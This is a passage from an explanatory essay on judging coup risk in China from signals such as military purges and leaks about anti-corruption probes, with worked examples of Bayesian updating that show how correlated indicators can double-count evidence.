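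In July 2026, Xi promoted two officers to general, and one of them took over the anti-corruption body, according to Digi24's *Generalii dispar, dosarele rămân*. Separating this job from Zhang's other one could make it harder for one person to abuse both. The appointment could also have been a routine way to ease Zhang's workload.

The China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argues that purges have hit the army's political officers and prosecutors while power has moved to an opaque disciplinary system with no outside check. This is a warning sign on the first indicator, although Xi may have ways of checking that system that outsiders cannot see.

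Observers also disagree about how to interpret the purges. According to Digi24, a Foreign Affairs analysis describes them as part of a process that strengthens discipline and obedience, while observers in Washington see weakness. Saunders, in *PLA Watch #17*, suspects that Xi decided he could no longer let the army monitor itself, but says it is unclear how far he was worried about corruption, loyalty, obedience or military performance. The number of purges is therefore weak evidence unless there is other evidence about why they happened.

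Leaks are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *China sees underground market for leaks on Xi's next corruption targets* describes online groups that charge up to 399 yuan ($59) for tips about officials under scrutiny. Some tips seem to come from officials, which suggests that they are leaking information about investigations. But other groups invent their tips. One official in Guizhou province used personnel information he had obtained to attract followers to accounts he ran with his relatives, which was disloyal in a sense but very different from plotting a coup.

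### From an indicator to odds

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to decide how much an indicator should change their mind. Let E be an observation, such as the sudden dismissal of a security chief:

new odds = old odds × P(E if risk is rising) / P(E if risk is falling)

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the risk of a coup is rising rather than falling. If a dismissal has a 60 percent chance of happening when risk is rising and a 30 percent chance when it is falling, then observing one moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is a 67 percent chance that risk is rising. The chance of a coup itself could still be much lower, such as 2 percent a year, up from 1 percent.

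The result also depends on the initial estimate. An analyst who first put the chance that risk was rising at only 20 percent would have odds of 1 to 4. The same dismissal would raise those odds to 2 to 4, or a 33 percent chance.

The absence of the dismissal would also be evidence. It has a 40 percent chance if risk is rising and a 70 percent chance if risk is falling, so an analyst who began with even odds would lower the probability that risk is rising to about 36 percent. An analyst who updates only when something alarming happens will gradually come to expect a coup.

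Two indicators that are each twice as likely under rising risk would move even odds to 4 to 1, but only if they were independent once we knew whether risk was rising. Related indicators are not. Suppose that the second indicator is a purge of ministers, which also has a 60 percent chance under rising risk and 30 percent under falling risk. A ruler who dismisses his security chief may remove that man's allies as part of the same decision. If the purge follows 90 percent of such dismissals when risk is rising and 80 percent when it is falling, the correct calculation is:

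(0.6/0.3) × (0.9/0.8) = 2.25

The odds are then 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent. Multiplying the two separate ratios would have counted most of the evidence twice and given odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

The three Chinese figures partly measure the same campaign, because a general such as He Weidong can appear in all of them. The first is the 36 confirmed military purges, and the second is the shrinking of the Central Military Commission. For the third, The Indian Express' *Fifth CPC plenum shows, in Xi Jinping’s China, no tiger is too* counts 51 expulsions from the party's current Central Committee, which elects the top leadership. The previous two committees lost 12 and 49 members.

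The probabilities in these examples are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would have to count how often each indicator appeared in regimes that later had coups or foiled plots and in regimes that did not. To avoid hindsight bias, they should record the indicators and their probabilities before they know the outcome.
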